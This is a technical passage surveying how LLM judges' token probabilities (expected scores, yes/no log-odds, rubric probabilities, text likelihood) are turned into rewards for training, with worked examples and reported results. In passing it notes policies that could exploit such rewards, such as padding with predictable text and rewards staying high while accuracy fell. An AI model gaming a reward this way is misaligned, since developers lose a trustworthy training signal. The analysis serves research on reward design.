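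$$s - \sqrt{\sum_{i<s} P(i)\,(s-i)^2}.$$

Ratings above the mean add nothing to this penalty, so a response does not suffer for a chance of being excellent.

The probability of superiority compares two distributions directly. If $X$ and $Y$ are ratings drawn independently for two responses, it is

$$P(X > Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = Y).$$

The expected score and the single most likely rating can differ. Suppose a judge gives response C a 6 with probability 0.10, a 7 with probability 0.80 and an 8 with probability 0.10. The judge suspects a serious error in response D and gives it a 2 with probability 0.15, an 8 with probability 0.60 and a 9 with probability 0.25.

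| Summary | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 7 | 8 |
| Mean | 7.00 | 7.35 |
| Probability of superiority over the other | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| First percentile | 6 | 2 |
| Risk-averse mean | 6.68 | 5.28 |

The first four rows favour D and the last two favour C. If the 15% usually reflects a real fault, a developer may well prefer C. Wang and colleagues found that summarising the rating distribution with some aversion to risk often improved accuracy. This may be because the worse response in a benchmark pair often has a specific fault that the judge only partly detects. The judge then puts a small probability on low ratings, which has little effect on the mean. This explanation is a guess, and the advantage may not carry over to tasks where the worse response is merely duller.

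As a reward, the first percentile ignores 99% of the distribution, and on a 9-level scale it will often give different responses the same score. It can also jump by several points when the probability of the lowest ratings rises from 0.9% to 1.1%. The risk-averse mean varies smoothly. When a confident guess leaves the judge split equally between 2 and 10, it lowers the score from the ordinary mean of 6 to about 3.2.

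The probability of superiority does not assign a number to a single output, so a developer would have to average it over the other completions for the prompt. Its rankings can also be cyclic. Suppose three responses have the equally likely ratings {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, each with a mean of 5. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

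A developer could also keep the whole rating distribution. *JudgeMoE* (2026) pools the distributions from several judges, with a learned weight for each judge on each example, then computes one expected score. In its ablations, which removed inputs one at a time, much of the useful signal came from the probabilities themselves, and separate measures of uncertainty added less. Averaging the judges' expected scores would discard that signal before the judges were combined. But the method needs training data and several judges, which makes it resource-intensive inside a training loop.

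### What a written rationale does to the distribution

All the figures in the first table come from judges that answered immediately. Wang and colleagues found that having the judge write a rationale first often lowered accuracy. This may be partly because the rating distribution narrows after a rationale.

A rating distribution read after one rationale leaves out the variance between rationales. The standard deviations that Wang and colleagues measured with and without a rationale give a rough estimate of its size. If writing a rationale left the total variance unchanged, the distribution after one rationale would show about 14% of it for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the rest would lie between the rationales the judge might have written. This probably overstates the omitted variance, because some reasoning correctly resolves uncertainty and reduces the total. The distribution after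 one rationale can't show whether the missing variance was omitted or resolved.

This can reduce accuracy. Suppose a judge that answers immediately gives response E an 8 with probability 0.8 and a 5 with probability 0.2, and gives response F the same ratings with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The expected scores are 7.4 and 6.8, so E ranks higher. Now suppose the judge first writes a rationale that settles on an 8 or a 5 with those same probabilities. After one rationale for each response, E scores higher 32% of the time, F scores higher 12% of the time, and they tie 56% of the time. If a tie counts as half correct, accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. The expected score can't break the ties because, after each rationale, it nearly equals the most likely rating. Greedy decoding of the rationale is even less accurate, since the most likely rationale leads to an 8 for both responses. Averaging over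 sampled rationales would recover the order, but about 40 rationales per response would be needed to make the gap twice its standard error.

A judge's first impression is often less accurate than the verdict it would reach by reasoning, but the example assumes the two are equally good. A judge may need to work through a calculation before it can tell whether an answer is right. In that case its immediate ratings are uninformative, however precisely a developer measures them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models that reason at length before a verdict with versions that do not, and found the reasoning judges clearly more accurate. On a multilingual version of RewardBench, the reasoning judges scored 84.5 and the others scored 75.6. Prompting techniques improved the judges that did not reason, but they still scored lower than the ones that did.

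These findings conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B wrote explanations because the prompt asked for them, whereas the later study used models with a dedicated reasoning mode. Switching off the reasoning in a recent reasoning model therefore won't necessarily improve its ratings. The accuracy figures for reasoning judges don't show whether the mean still beats the mode after the model finishes reasoning.

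*TrustJudge* includes one small test of that, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason from the outputs of a larger reasoning model. Its conflict ratio fell from 58.8% with printed ratings on a 5-point scale to 49.3% with expected scores on a 100-point scale. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B had a ratio of 29.7% even with printed ratings. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged the distilled model's ability to judge, but variation between its chains of reasoning could produce the same result. One distilled 8-billion-parameter model is also weak evidence about reasoning judges in general.

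Variation between chains does affect stronger judges. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe single verdicts from reasoning judges as noisy. They draw many independent samples, each with its own reasoning and rating, and combine them using a model of how often the judge prefers either response or declares a tie. Their method compares pairs of responses, but it averages over the variation between chains, which a score read after a single rationale leaves out.

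### Whether the probabilities mean what they appear to

Using the expected score assumes that a probability of 0.4 on "8" is a well-founded estimate. The usual standard for such estimates is calibration, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines as follows: a predictor is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the predictions it makes with confidence $p$ are correct. A quality rating has no correct answer in that sense. The closest equivalent is to check whether people give an 8 to 40% of the responses for which the judge assigns "8" a probability of 0.4.

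The expected score can be right even when the judge is poorly calibrated. If a judge divides its probability equally between 6 and 8 for responses that people always rate 7, its expected score is still exactly 7. Overconfidence does more damage because it can change which response scores higher. Suppose people would rate one response an 8 with probability 0.55 and a 3 with probability 0.45, for a mean of 5.75, and would always rate another a 7. A judge that puts 0.88 on the 8 and 0.12 on the 3 gives the first response an expected score of 7.4, so it wrongly ranks that response above the second even if it correctly gives the second a 7.

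Rescaling the scores afterwards cannot fix this. Landesberg proves that a strictly increasing transformation of a judge's scores never changes which response to a prompt scores highest. The developer has to change the distribution before taking its mean, or change the judge.

Landesberg also measured how overconfident token probabilities can be, using a judge's probability that the first response, A, was better in each of 490 pairs. Where the token probability for A was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but A won only 61% of those pairs. Where it was below 0.2, it averaged 0.03, but A won 31%. When the judge was prompted to state the probability as a number instead, the average error over five bands of probability fell from 0.27 to 0.12. The proposed explanation is that a judge limited to printing "A" or "B" has already settled on an answer, while a prompt for a probability makes it account for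 uncertainty. Other judges may behave differently, since either a model's token probabilities or its stated confidence can be well calibrated when the other is not.

These were pairwise verdicts, and a rating scale gives the judge more room to express doubt. There is less evidence on ratings. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) compared a model's probabilities for score tokens with the scores that a separate judge gave. Without extra training, the model did better on middling scores than on very high or very low ones. Such errors would affect the best and worst outputs, which tend to receive the largest positive and negative weights in training. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models on a benchmark for judges, including reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, so overconfidence is not confined to small or old judges.

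Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between the spread of a judge's rating distribution and human disagreement, so a wide distribution is weak evidence that people would disagree about the response. A risk-averse reward penalises this spread. If the spread mostly reflects the judge's unfamiliarity with a style or subject, the penalty will push the policy towards outputs that are more familiar to the judge.

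### From better choices to better training

This evidence all concerns how well a summary ranks existing responses. Wang and colleagues did not test its effect on RLAIF, as they note in their limitations, and their tie analysis suggests why that effect is hard to predict. When two responses have the same modal rating, the mean can still favor one. On RewardBench, that preference was wrong in 28% of those pairs for GPT-4o and 31% for Llama-3.1-8B. If these errors are random, they should largely cancel over many prompts and the policy still gains, but errors with a shared cause, such as a slight bias toward longer answers, will accumulate during training.

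*TrustJudge* comes closest to a training test. It used judges' scores to select preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 questions, then trained two models on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with a baseline's on 805 questions. Replacing printed 5-point ratings with expected scores on a 100-point scale raised the length-corrected win rate from 19.1% to 20.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.8% to 18.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

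Both models improved, but win rates near 20% on 805 questions have a standard error of up to about 1.4 points, so gains of this size could be chance. The experiment also changed the scale and the summary together, and a language model did the final judging. The scores only selected pairs before training began, so the policy could not search for outputs that a judge overrates.

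## Scores from yes-or-no probabilities and from the likelihood of text

A yes-or-no question is a rating scale with two levels. If "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1, the expected score is

$$0\cdot P(\text{no}) + 1\cdot P(\text{yes}) = P(\text{yes}).$$

Rewarding a policy with the probability of "yes" instead of the printed verdict therefore means using the mean of a rating distribution rather than its mode.

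"Yes" and "No" are usually single tokens, so this scale avoids the trouble with "10" and with decimals. But the two probabilities sum to one, so the probability of "yes", $p$, determines the whole distribution, and the spread adds no information beyond the mean. A $p$ of 0.5 may reflect a judgment that the answer is half right or complete uncertainty about whether it is right. The risk-averse mean can't separate these cases either, because on this scale it equals $p\,(1-\sqrt{1-p})$, which rises whenever $p$ rises and so ranks responses exactly as $p$ does.

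### Three readouts of the same two tokens

Let $y$ and $n$ be the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before any renormalisation. Developers turn them into a score in three ways:

$$r = \frac{y}{y+n}, \qquad d = y - n, \qquad \ell = \log y - \log n.$$

Here $r$ is the renormalised probability, $d$ is the difference, and $\ell$ is the log-odds. The table gives all three for a confident and an uncertain verdict.

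| Verdict | P(yes) | P(no) | Other text | Renormalised | Difference | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 3.87 |
| Uncertain | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

The renormalised probability is the sigmoid of the log-odds, $r = \sigma(\ell)$, so the two always rank single responses in the same order. The difference, $d = (y+n)(2r-1)$, can rank them differently because it shrinks towards zero as the judge puts more probability on text other than yes or no. For example, a response with $y = 0.50$ and $n = 0.10$ has a higher renormalised probability than one with $y = 0.75$ and $n = 0.25$ (0.83 against 0.75), but a lower difference (0.40 against 0.50).

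The readouts respond very differently to changes in the probability of "yes" when it is near 0 or 1. Suppose it rises from 0.98 to 0.998 and "no" takes the rest. The renormalised probability rises by 0.018 and the difference by 0.036. The log-odds rise from 3.9 to 6.2, as much as they would if the probability had gone from 0.50 to 0.91. Log-odds are just as sensitive near 0. They are also unbounded, so a program that rounds a tiny $P(\text{no})$ to zero will return an infinite reward.

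Whether the developer uses probabilities or log-odds as rewards can change which completions training encourages. Take three completions with renormalised probabilities of 0.50, 0.95 and 0.999. If the rewards are these probabilities, group normalisation gives advantages of −1.41, 0.60 and 0.81. If the rewards are log-odds, the advantages are −1.16, −0.12 and 1.28, so training pushes slightly against the completion that the judge approved with 95% confidence.

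Log-odds are the better choice if the judge's last few percentage points of confidence track quality. Landesberg measured overconfidence in pairwise verdicts, which is a reason to doubt this. With an overconfident judge, log-odds would magnify differences that are mostly noise.

### A third answer for rules that do not apply

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, needed fine-grained scores to find the five of their 100 safety rules on which two responses differed most. They first prompted their judge, Llama3-70B-Instruct, to output a score between 0 and 1 for each rule. Most scores were 0, 0.5 or 1, which left too many rules tied. They then asked the judge whether the response followed each rule and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

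When a rule did not apply to the conversation, such as a rule about protecting animals in a conversation about cybercrime, neither "Yes" nor "No" made sense, and the judge's forced choice between them fluctuated. The researchers added "Irrelevant" as a third answer, which took most of the probability in these cases. They also changed their score to $P(\text{Yes}) - P(\text{No})$.

The difference $P(\text{Yes}) - P(\text{No})$ suits a judge that can also answer "Irrelevant". Suppose the judge gives "Irrelevant" a probability of 0.96, "Yes" 0.03 and "No" 0.01. The difference is 0.02, which is close to neutral. Renormalising over "Yes" and "No" gives 0.75, which looks like moderate approval, and $P(\text{Yes})$ alone gives 0.03, which looks like a serious violation. The difference is also an expected score, on a scale where "Yes" is worth 1, "Irrelevant" 0 and "No" −1.

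The published examples suggest that this worked imperfectly. In one, the prompt asked for pet topics for a short video, and the two responses differed by 0.53 on a rule about privacy-preserving practices, although neither discussed privacy and the closest either came was a mention of pet cameras. Choosing the rules with the largest differences also tends to select the remaining noise, since the largest of 100 noisy differences is probably large partly by chance.

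Li and colleagues averaged the scores on five selected rules to decide which response in each pair was better, and trained a reward model on 1,000 such pairs. Its safety score on RewardBench rose from 92.7 to 95.1. They then used it to train two small Llama models, whose average scores on a safety benchmark rose from 54.2 to 56.8 and from 76.7 to 77.4. These results support the pipeline as a whole but don't show how much the readout contributed, because no experiment compared the difference with typed scores or with $P(\text{Yes})$ while keeping everything else the same. The researchers also note that the score's range doesn't matter for their purposes, since they use the score only for comparisons. The range would matter if the score itself were the reward.

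### Generative verifiers

*Generative Verifiers*, a 2024 paper by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, introduced the present form of checking solutions with an answer token's probability. A verifier is a model that estimates whether a solution is correct. Developers had usually built one by adding a numeric output to a language model and training it as a classifier. Zhang and colleagues instead used ordinary next-token prediction to train the model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution was correct, and took the probability of "Yes" as the score. Such a verifier can still generate text, so it can write a rationale before its verdict. They sampled several rationales and averaged the probability of "Yes" across them.

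They used the scores mainly to choose the best of several finished solutions. Later work often prompts an ordinary model without training it as a verifier, uses the probability as a reward during training, and may ask a separate question about each requirement that an answer should meet. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* credits another source for the method, a 2024 score for how well a text will satisfy a constraint.

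### Rubrics and sums of probabilities

A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, each with a weight. A rubric for a physics question might require the correct final value, an explanation of why energy is conserved, and units throughout. The judge considers one criterion at a time. If $p_j$ is the probability that the response meets criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight, the score is

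$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The hard version replaces each $p_j$ with 1 or 0, according to the printed verdict. Suppose the weights are 3, 1 and 1, and a judge gives one response probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and another 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. Both responses get a hard score of 0.80, but their probability scores are 0.74 and 0.62. If the probabilities are calibrated, $\hat R$ is exactly the expected hard score, even when the criteria depend on one another, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

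Summing log-odds across criteria is riskier than summing probabilities. With two equally weighted criteria, a response with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.30 averages 0.65, while a response with 0.85 on both averages 0.85. Averaging log-odds reverses the order, giving the first response 3.03 and the second 1.74, because near-certainty on one criterion outweighs a probable failure on the other. Summing probabilities prevents this by limiting each criterion's contribution to its weight.

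A method can have access to the judge's probability without using it to set the size of the reward. *Grad2Reward* gives an all-or-nothing reward for each criterion and uses the gradient of the verdict's log-probability only to estimate how much each token of the response influenced the judge. It then divides the reward among the tokens in proportion to that influence. The shares sum to one, so the total reward for a "True" verdict is the same whether the judge gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

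### Small judges with three readouts

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared hard verdicts and probabilities on the same rubrics. They wanted to know whether small models could replace the large judges that rubric training usually needs. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model read a question, a response and one criterion, and the researchers extracted its verdict in three ways.

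The first was the typed answer, "Yes" or "No", with unreadable output counted as invalid. The second was the log-odds of the two tokens, which the researchers converted to a probability with the sigmoid when they needed a soft score. The third was a probe, a small linear classifier that uses the judge's internal activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the response meets the criterion. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged but, unlike the other two methods, requires labelled examples.

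GPT-4o supplied the reference labels for two test collections. PointRubric has 1,042 general questions, each with four responses, two mandatory criteria with weight 3 and four softer criteria with weight 1. RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 questions from the science data of *Rubrics as Rewards*, each with two responses and 6 to 11 criteria. In a human check of 600 PointRubric decisions, weighted agreement with GPT-4o was 90.9%, and most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

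The table gives results on held-out questions for judges without fine-tuning. The PointRubric figures are weighted accuracy. The science figures are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "Yes" and "No", which weights both answers equally even when one is much more common.

| Judge | PointRubric: typed | PointRubric: log-odds | Science: typed | Science: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.413 | 0.433 |
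| 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.443 | 0.449 |
| 4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.496 | 0.738 |
| 8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.609 | 0.756 |

The log-odds did better in all eight comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. But these figures don't test whether soft scores are better than hard ones, because Xie and colleagues used zero as the cutoff for the log-odds, which picks the more likely of the two answers. A judge that always printed the more likely answer after the same prompt would get the same results, so the advantage must come from something else, such as typed outputs that did not parse, or differences in the prompt and the decoding.

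After the judges were fine-tuned on GPT-4o's verdicts, the log-odds scored higher than the typed verdicts in only five of eight comparisons. On PointRubric, the 1.7B judge's typed verdicts improved from 0.518 to 0.902, while its log-odds fell from 0.766 to 0.713. Fine-tuning had taught the judge to type a list of verdicts at once, but the test asked about one criterion. This mismatch may have affected the token probabilities more than the typed verdicts.

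In one test, the researchers compared soft sums with hard ones on a harder set of 1,200 science responses, which included answers from two other model families. They computed each response's full rubric score both ways and compared it with GPT-4o's. The 1.7B judge's average error was 0.471 with typed verdicts and 0.405 with probabilities. This is weak support for probabilities, because soft scores lie closer to the middle of the scale and so have fewer extreme errors even when they rank responses no better.

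The probes did best by far on the science questions. With the 1.7B model, the probe reached 0.835, compared with 0.443 for typed verdicts and 0.449 for log-odds. Most of the errors in the typed verdicts were undeserved approvals. For example, one answer stated that stars release energy by fusing hydrogen into helium, and the judge approved it on a criterion that also required an explanation of how mass becomes energy. The probe marked that criterion as unmet, as GPT-4o had.

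Part of the probe's lead over the log-odds may come from the cutoff, which the researchers chose using labelled data for the probe but fixed at zero for the log-odds. A judge that approves too readily could have log-odds that are all too high but in roughly the right order. It would do badly on a test of yes-or-no labels, but its log-odds could still be a useful reward, since group normalisation removes any constant that the judge adds to every response's score.

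### Rubric probabilities as rewards

Xie and colleagues then ran training experiments, which did not include the log-odds. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science prompts, with four responses per prompt, and changed only the source of the reward. The reward came from probes in four runs and from an 8B judge's typed verdicts in a fifth. GPT-4o graded each final policy on 100 held-out questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

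The table compares three of the reward sources. The agreement column gives the results of repeating the test on fixed science responses, for which the researchers fitted the probes separately. The spread is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of four responses, averaged over eight saved groups.

| Reward source | Agreement with GPT-4o | Spread within a group | Trained policy's score |
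|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| 8B typed verdicts | 0.609 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o but trained the worst policy of the three. By the checkpoint used for the comparison, it gave every response in every saved group a reward above 0.95. The researchers conclude that rewards this similar carry little information about which response is better. Group normalisation can make this worse, because dividing by the standard deviation can turn differences of 0.0005 into advantages of ordinary size, and the policy then learns from whatever produced those differences. Typed verdicts preserved far more variation in these groups, even though each criterion contributed only 0 or 1, so a probability is a finer score only when it isn't close to 0 or 1.

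The 1.7B probe's lead over the typed verdicts is uncertain. Each score comes from a single training run, and the 95% intervals overlap considerably (0.573 to 0.708 for the probe and 0.523 to 0.662 for the verdicts). The probe also had an advantage over the typed judge because it had learned from GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o graded the final policies. In a blind human comparison, the probe-trained policy won on 72 of 100 examples and the untrained one on 6, so the improvement over the starting point is real. There was no such comparison with the policy trained on typed verdicts.

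The saving in computation is clearer. The 8B typed judge used 24.98 hours of judging time, and the 1.7B probe used 2.33. Total training time fell by much less, from about 11.2 hours to 8.9, because judging ran in parallel and the other parts of training took just as long.

### Rewarding a student with the judge's yes

*Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* does use yes-or-no token probabilities as the reward during training, to teach mathematics to a much smaller model. The reward is

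$$R = \begin{cases}\sigma(\ell/\tau) & \text{if } \sigma(\ell/\tau) \ge a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds, $\tau$ a temperature and $a$ a cutoff. At $\tau = 1$ the sigmoid gives the ordinary renormalised probability. A higher temperature spreads out confident verdicts. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998 differ by 0.018, but at $\tau = 4$ they become about 0.73 and 0.82, a gap five times as wide. The cutoff works in the opposite direction for weak solutions, since everything below it earns the same zero.

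Before any training, the researchers tested whether several scores could distinguish a correct solution from an incorrect one to the same question. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the yes-or-no reward was higher for the correct solution in 88.0% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 93.0% of pairs from SVAMP, a similar set. For a typed rating from 1 to 10 under a fixed rubric, the figures were 74.5% and 82.0%. The test counted ties as errors, which put the typed rating at a disadvantage. The typed rating also used a different prompt, so the gap is not due only to using a probability instead of a printed number.

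The main student in the training experiments on school mathematics was Galactica-125M, which has 125 million parameters. The table gives its accuracy on GSM8K after training with different rewards.

| Source of the reward | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking against known answers | 7,356 labelled | 30.5% |
| Judge's yes-or-no probability | 385,500 unlabelled | 33.1% |
| Checking against answers from GPT-4 | the same 385,500 | 36.0% |
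| Judge's probability plus a trained reranker | the same 385,500 | 40.7% |

Training with the judge's reward worked better than training with the known answers, but it used more than fifty times as many questions. On the same questions, the judge's reward did worse than checking the student's answer against one written by GPT-4, even though GPT-4's answers were noisy. Combining the judge's reward with a reranker, a separate model trained to estimate whether a solution is correct, made it much stronger. That suggests the two rewards make partly different mistakes.

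A better-matched comparison uses the AIME, a school mathematics competition. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B on problems from 1983 to 2023, with rewards based on either the known answers or a Qwen3.5-9B judge. On the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams, training with the judge gave accuracies of 12.0%, 16.9% and 12.7%, and training with the known answers gave 10.7%, 15.1% and 11.0%. The judge's advantage was below two points each year, and each year's exam has only 30 problems. Adding 14,110 unlabelled problems to the training with the judge raised its accuracies to 15.5%, 18.3% and 13.0%.

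In some runs that relied on the judge alone, the student's accuracy fell sharply while its rewards stayed high. Mixing in problems with known answers prevented this and gave the best results on all three AIME exams.

Neither these experiments nor the work of Xie and colleagues compares a policy trained on a judge's probabilities with one trained on the same judge's hard yes-or-no labels, keeping everything else the same. Finer scores are a plausible reason to prefer the probability, but neither study provides direct evidence that using it produces a better policy.

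### The likelihood of the response itself

A judge can also score a response without giving a verdict, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. The simplest score is the average likelihood of the response's tokens. This assumes that a good response resembles what the judge would have written.

The distillation study tested this score on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. With Qwen3-8B, it ranked the correct solution higher in 81.5% of GSM8K pairs, compared with 88.0% for the yes-or-no reward. On the AIME, it did slightly better than the yes-or-no reward, with 93.6% against 91.0%. With Gemma3-12B, its accuracy was only 49.5% on GSM8K and 37.2% on the AIME, while the same model's yes-or-no scores reached 85.0% and 84.6%. On the AIME, the wrong solution was usually more predictable to Gemma than the right one.

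Length distorts the score, and averaging only partly corrects this. The log-probability of a whole text is a sum of negative numbers, one for each token, so longer responses tend to get lower totals. Dividing by the number of tokens removes that penalty, but it lets predictable padding raise the score. If a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.7, adding 100 tokens that average −0.1 raises the overall average to −0.4. Repetition and stock phrases are predictable, so a policy trained on this reward could improve its score by using more of them.

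### The response under contrasting prompts

One remedy is to compute the likelihood twice, under instructions that pull in opposite directions, and compare the results. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, do this with a positive prompt $p_+$, which describes an assistant that follows strict ethical rules, and a negative prompt $p_-$, which describes one that will write anything. For a question $q$ and responses $a_1$ and $a_2$, their score is

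$$R(q,a_1,a_2) = \log\frac{\pi(a_1\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_1\mid p_-,q)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_2\mid p_-,q)}.$$

Each logarithm is a sum over the tokens of one response. A token that is equally likely under both prompts contributes zero, so ordinary fluency has little effect on the sum. The sum comes mostly from words that one instruction makes more likely than the other does. If a refusal has a log-probability of −40 under the positive prompt and −46 under the negative one, its log-ratio is 6. If a harmful answer has log-probabilities of −90 and −85 under the same prompts, its log-ratio is −5, and $R$ is 6 − (−5) = 11.

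The method assumes that a token which makes a response safer is more likely under the positive prompt. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because it is hard to model how the two prompts affect the same text. The assumption can fail when a prompt changes tone more than substance. Phrases such as "As an AI" may become much more likely under the positive prompt, and a response that contains them will score well even if the rest is harmful.

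The way the pairs are made adds another difficulty. The same model writes $a_1$ under the positive prompt and $a_2$ under the negative one. If it samples from the distributions that the formula uses, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi_-) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_-\,\|\,\pi_+),$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the model's distributions under the two prompts. Neither term can be negative. The score therefore favours $a_1$ on average whether or not $a_1$ is safer, and only its variation from pair to pair can provide evidence about quality.

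Length matters here too, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If each token adds an average of 0.02 in favour of the positive prompt, a 50-token response gets a log-ratio of 1 and a 300-token response gets 6. The researchers clamp $R$ between a lower and an upper bound to limit the effect of extreme scores. They use it as a margin in direct preference optimisation, so that training pushes the two responses further apart when $R$ is larger. They consider the score a poor fit for reinforcement learning because it applies to pairs. But the formula subtracts one term from another, and each term involves only one response, so a developer could use either term as a pointwise reward.

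The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers reported that contrasting prompts identified the better response more accurately than asking the same models to name it. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies on a set of safety questions. The 7B policy won 56% of comparisons against one trained by conventional AI feedback and lost 8%. That opponent was weak, having barely improved on the original model on a separate measure of harmfulness, from 6.28 to 6.12, where lower is better. A comparison with a version of the method that omits the score better isolates what the score adds. The full method won 30% of those comparisons, lost 17% and tied 53%.

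### A likely reply and a completed assessment

The judge can also score a response by the likelihood of text that comes after it. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, compute the likelihood of the user's next message. If a satisfied reply such as "Thanks, that solved it" is more likely after one response than after another, the first scores higher. The method assumes that a language model can predict how people would react and that their reactions reflect quality. The researchers reported that, on several benchmarks, it matched strong reward models trained on human or GPT-4 labels. They then used it to select pairs for preference training, which made the resulting policy more helpful.

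The scored text here is the same for every response, so a long response doesn't lower the total just by containing more tokens. But a response's style can still affect the score. Ending with "I hope this helps!" makes "Thanks" more likely even when the advice is wrong, and ending with a necessary question makes an answer more likely than thanks. Comparing a satisfied reply with a dissatisfied one removes some of this effect, because a polite ending may make both less likely than a simple goodbye.

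*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* applies the idea to the steps of a solution. A process reward model evaluates individual steps as well as the final result, and building one usually requires labels for many steps. An assessment template, fixed wording that states a judgement about the solution, can replace some of those labels. For example, a simple template might add "This step is" after each step, and the score would compare the probabilities that the next word is "correct" or "incorrect".

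This assumes that the model checks the mathematics when it completes the template. It might instead continue a pattern, since after "correct" has appeared four times in a row, a fifth is likely whatever the next step contains. The number of steps also matters if a developer multiplies the probabilities. At 0.95 per step, a solution with 5 steps scores 0.77 and one with 20 steps scores 0.36, so a policy trained on that product would learn to write fewer steps. Averaging the logarithms removes this penalty, but it allows a policy to offset one bad step with many trivial ones.

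## Training a judge so that its expected score is accurate

A developer who has responses with known ratings can train the judge on them, which can help when the judge ranks responses in the wrong order, a problem that rescaling its scores can't fix. But the usual training loss for language models ignores the size of a rating error, so several groups have changed it.

### Cross-entropy and squared error

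The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log P(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the label, the rating in the training data. This loss depends only on the label's probability, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the other ratings. Suppose the label is 5 and two judges both give "5" a probability of 0.6. One puts the remaining 0.4 on "4" and the other on "1". Both have the same loss, but their expected scores are 4.6 and 3.4.

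| Remaining 0.4 on | Cross-entropy | Expected score | Squared error of the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 4.6 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 3.4 | 2.56 |

Cross-entropy treats the two judges as equally good, while the second judge's squared error is 16 times as large.

The two losses also push the logits differently. With $s$ as the expected score and $z_k$ as the logit of rating $k$, the gradients are

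$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\bigl[-\log P(y^*)\bigr] = P(k) - \mathbf{1}[k=y^*], \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}(s-y^*)^2 = 2(s-y^*)\,P(k)\,(k-s),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y^*]$ is 1 for the label and 0 for every other rating. Take a judge that gives "1", "4" and "5" probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so that its expected score is 4. With a label of 5, cross-entropy pushes "1" and "4" down equally hard. Squared error pushes "1" down, pushes "5" up and leaves "4" alone, because 4 is already the mean.

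With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training with cross-entropy would produce the right mean score. This is because cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, as Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, meaning that its average is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Real judges fall short of these conditions, and cross-entropy doesn't penalize them more for putting probability on scores far from the label than on scores near it.

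Squared error has weaknesses of its own, which are good reasons to train with cross-entropy as well. First, a confidently wrong judge would learn slowly. If the judge puts 0.999 on "1" and 0.001 on "5" when the label is 5, the squared-error gradient on the logit of "5" is only about 0.03 in size, compared with almost 1 for cross-entropy. Second, squared error constrains only the mean, so a judge that should split its probability equally between 4 and 5 could instead put 7/8 on 5 and 1/8 on 1.

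### Why the mean is the best guess

Let $Y$ be the rating that a response would receive from a randomly chosen annotator, with mean $\mu$, and let $v$ be the score that the judge reports. Writing $v-Y$ as $(v-\mu)+(\mu-Y)$ and squaring gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-Y)^2\bigr] = (v-\mu)^2 + 2(v-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[\mu-Y] + \operatorname{Var}(Y).$$

The middle term is zero because $\mathbb{E}[Y]=\mu$, and the variance does not depend on $v$. The expected squared error is therefore lowest when $v=\mu$.

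The best single guess depends on how error is measured. The median minimises the expected absolute error, and the mode maximises the chance of an exact match. Lukasik and colleagues give the example of a product review for which a model assigns probabilities of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five. The mode is 5, the median is 3 and the mean is 3.2. If those probabilities are right, the expected squared error is 6.0 for a guess of 5 and 2.76 for a guess of 3.2.

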